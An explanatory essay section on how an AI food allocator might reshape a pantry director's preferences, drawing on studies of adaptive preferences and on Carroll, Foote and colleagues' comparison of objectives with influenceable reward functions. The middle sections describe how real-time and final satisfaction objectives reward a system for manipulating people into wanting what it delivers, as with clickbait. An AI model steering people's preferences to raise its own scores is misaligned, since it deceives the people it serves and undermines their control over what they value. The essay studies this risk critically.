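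Retesting takes no food from anyone, but many people drop out. Of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks in Keswani and colleagues' study, 404 completed three sessions and 132 completed all five. If the directors with the most at stake are the most likely to keep answering, a larger share of the answers in later rounds will be shaded, even if no individual director's answers have changed.

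Keswani and colleagues also found that some people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. These people may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. The researchers conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and suggest collecting people's reasons as well. Reasons may help distinguish fatigue from reflection, but a director who shades her choices can also invent reasons for them.

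### Which preferences should count

If the tests show that deliveries really changed what the director wants, the designer still has to decide whether to serve her earlier preference, her later one, or the one she would hold after careful thought.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster argued against relying on the later preference. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. If welfare consists of satisfied preferences, keeping the grapes from him does no harm. But he dislikes them only because he cannot have them, so his dislike is a poor justification for keeping them from him. Elster called such preferences adaptive and distinguished them from preferences that people acquire through learning or change on purpose.

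Donald Bruckner replied in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. He judges a preference by how the person herself appraises it, even if a lack of options produced it. There is also a practical reason to be careful about discounting adaptive preferences. People with few options have probably adapted the most, so an allocator that did this would give the least weight to the poorest pantries.

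The food example has two versions. In the first, the allocator replaces a pantry's usual mixed load with bread, and within a month the director has given up on fresh food and planned her menus around bread. In the second, it replaces the mixed load with fresh produce, and within a month she has bought a cold store and planned her menus around produce. The table gives both versions the same invented monthly values. Going back to the usual load for a month restores her earlier view.

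| | Usual load | New load |
|---|---|---|
| Her view before adapting | 6 | 3 |
| Her view after adapting | 5 | 8 |

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study decisions of this kind, where a system's actions can change the utility function a person uses to judge those actions. They compare eight objectives a designer might choose. The next table applies each objective to 12 months of deliveries, assuming the director would have kept receiving the usual load without the allocator.

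| Objective | Whose view counts | Load chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Her view in each month | New (91 against 72) |
| Final | Her view at the end, applied to every month | New (96 against 72) |
| Initial | Her view at the start, applied to every month | Usual (72 against 36) |
| Natural shifts | The view she would have held in each month without the allocator | Usual |
| Constrained real-time | Her view in each month, which the allocator must not alter | Usual |
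| Myopic | Her current view, looking only one month ahead | Usual |
| Privileged | One view that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every view she could come to hold, none of which may judge the result worse than having no allocator | Usual |

The real-time and final objectives reward the allocator for making the director easier to satisfy, so it can manipulate the director without anyone intending it. Under the real-time objective, switching to bread loses three points in the first month and gains two in every later month, so it is worthwhile over any period of three months or more. For a simplified case with two possible utility functions and one irreversible change between them, Carroll and colleagues prove that a system that maximises real-time satisfaction will bring about the change if average satisfaction is higher afterwards and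 the system plans far enough ahead.

The final objective doesn't need a long horizon, because the new load already scores 8 against 6 over a single month. Ordinary retraining lacks this incentive because it does not plan ahead, though it can still drift to the same result. An allocator trained to maximise people's reported satisfaction over several years would have the incentive.

A system that serves the director's initial view keeps out the bread, but it also keeps out the produce, even if she would have come to value it. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in and point out that periodic retraining may not end it. The director will keep asking for the usual load as long as she keeps getting it.

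A short planning horizon removes some incentives to influence people but hides the later damage that other incentives cause. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks now and erodes trust later. A food allocator that planned only a month ahead might likewise send sweets that leave the shelves quickly, even if clients later stopped relying on the pantry for proper meals.

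Unambiguous improvement is the most cautious objective, and it often rules out any change. A food allocator also has no neutral default, because every load has to go somewhere. The obvious baseline is the dispatchers' old routine, which gave a few organisations most of the food. If the designer required that no organisation be worse off according to any view it might come to hold, the allocator could hardly correct that imbalance.

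None of these objectives can reject the bread and accept the produce from the numbers alone, because the numbers are identical. Carroll and colleagues note that in their own examples, too, a different story about the same mathematics can make the system's influence look welcome. Their examples prove that each objective can fail or be too cautious, but don't show how often. They also assume that the designer already knows how people's preferences change.

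The designer can use the privileged objective to tell the two versions apart, but only because she has decided which view is correct. Her best candidate for that view may be the director's considered preference. A director who has tried both loads, knows what other pantries receive and has nothing to gain from her answer is well placed to judge. But she may have adapted so fully that she sincerely endorses the bread. She can also shade her answer if she suspects it will affect deliveries.

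Her latest answers are not a good substitute. Keswani and colleagues note that some methods give recent choices more weight, which suits people whose preferences have matured but not people who are tired or distracted. If an allocator has been running for years, its deliveries may also have influenced the latest answers most.

Asking people in advance how they are willing to change may be more useful. The basic model that Carroll and colleagues use cannot directly represent what a person thinks about having her preferences changed, and they suggest adding this. People asked in advance may refuse changes whose benefits they cannot yet appreciate, but their answers can distinguish the two directors, whose utilities are the same. The director who bought a cold store knew she would come to rely on produce. The one who gave up on fresh food after a month of bread never agreed to that change, and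 would probably have refused if asked.
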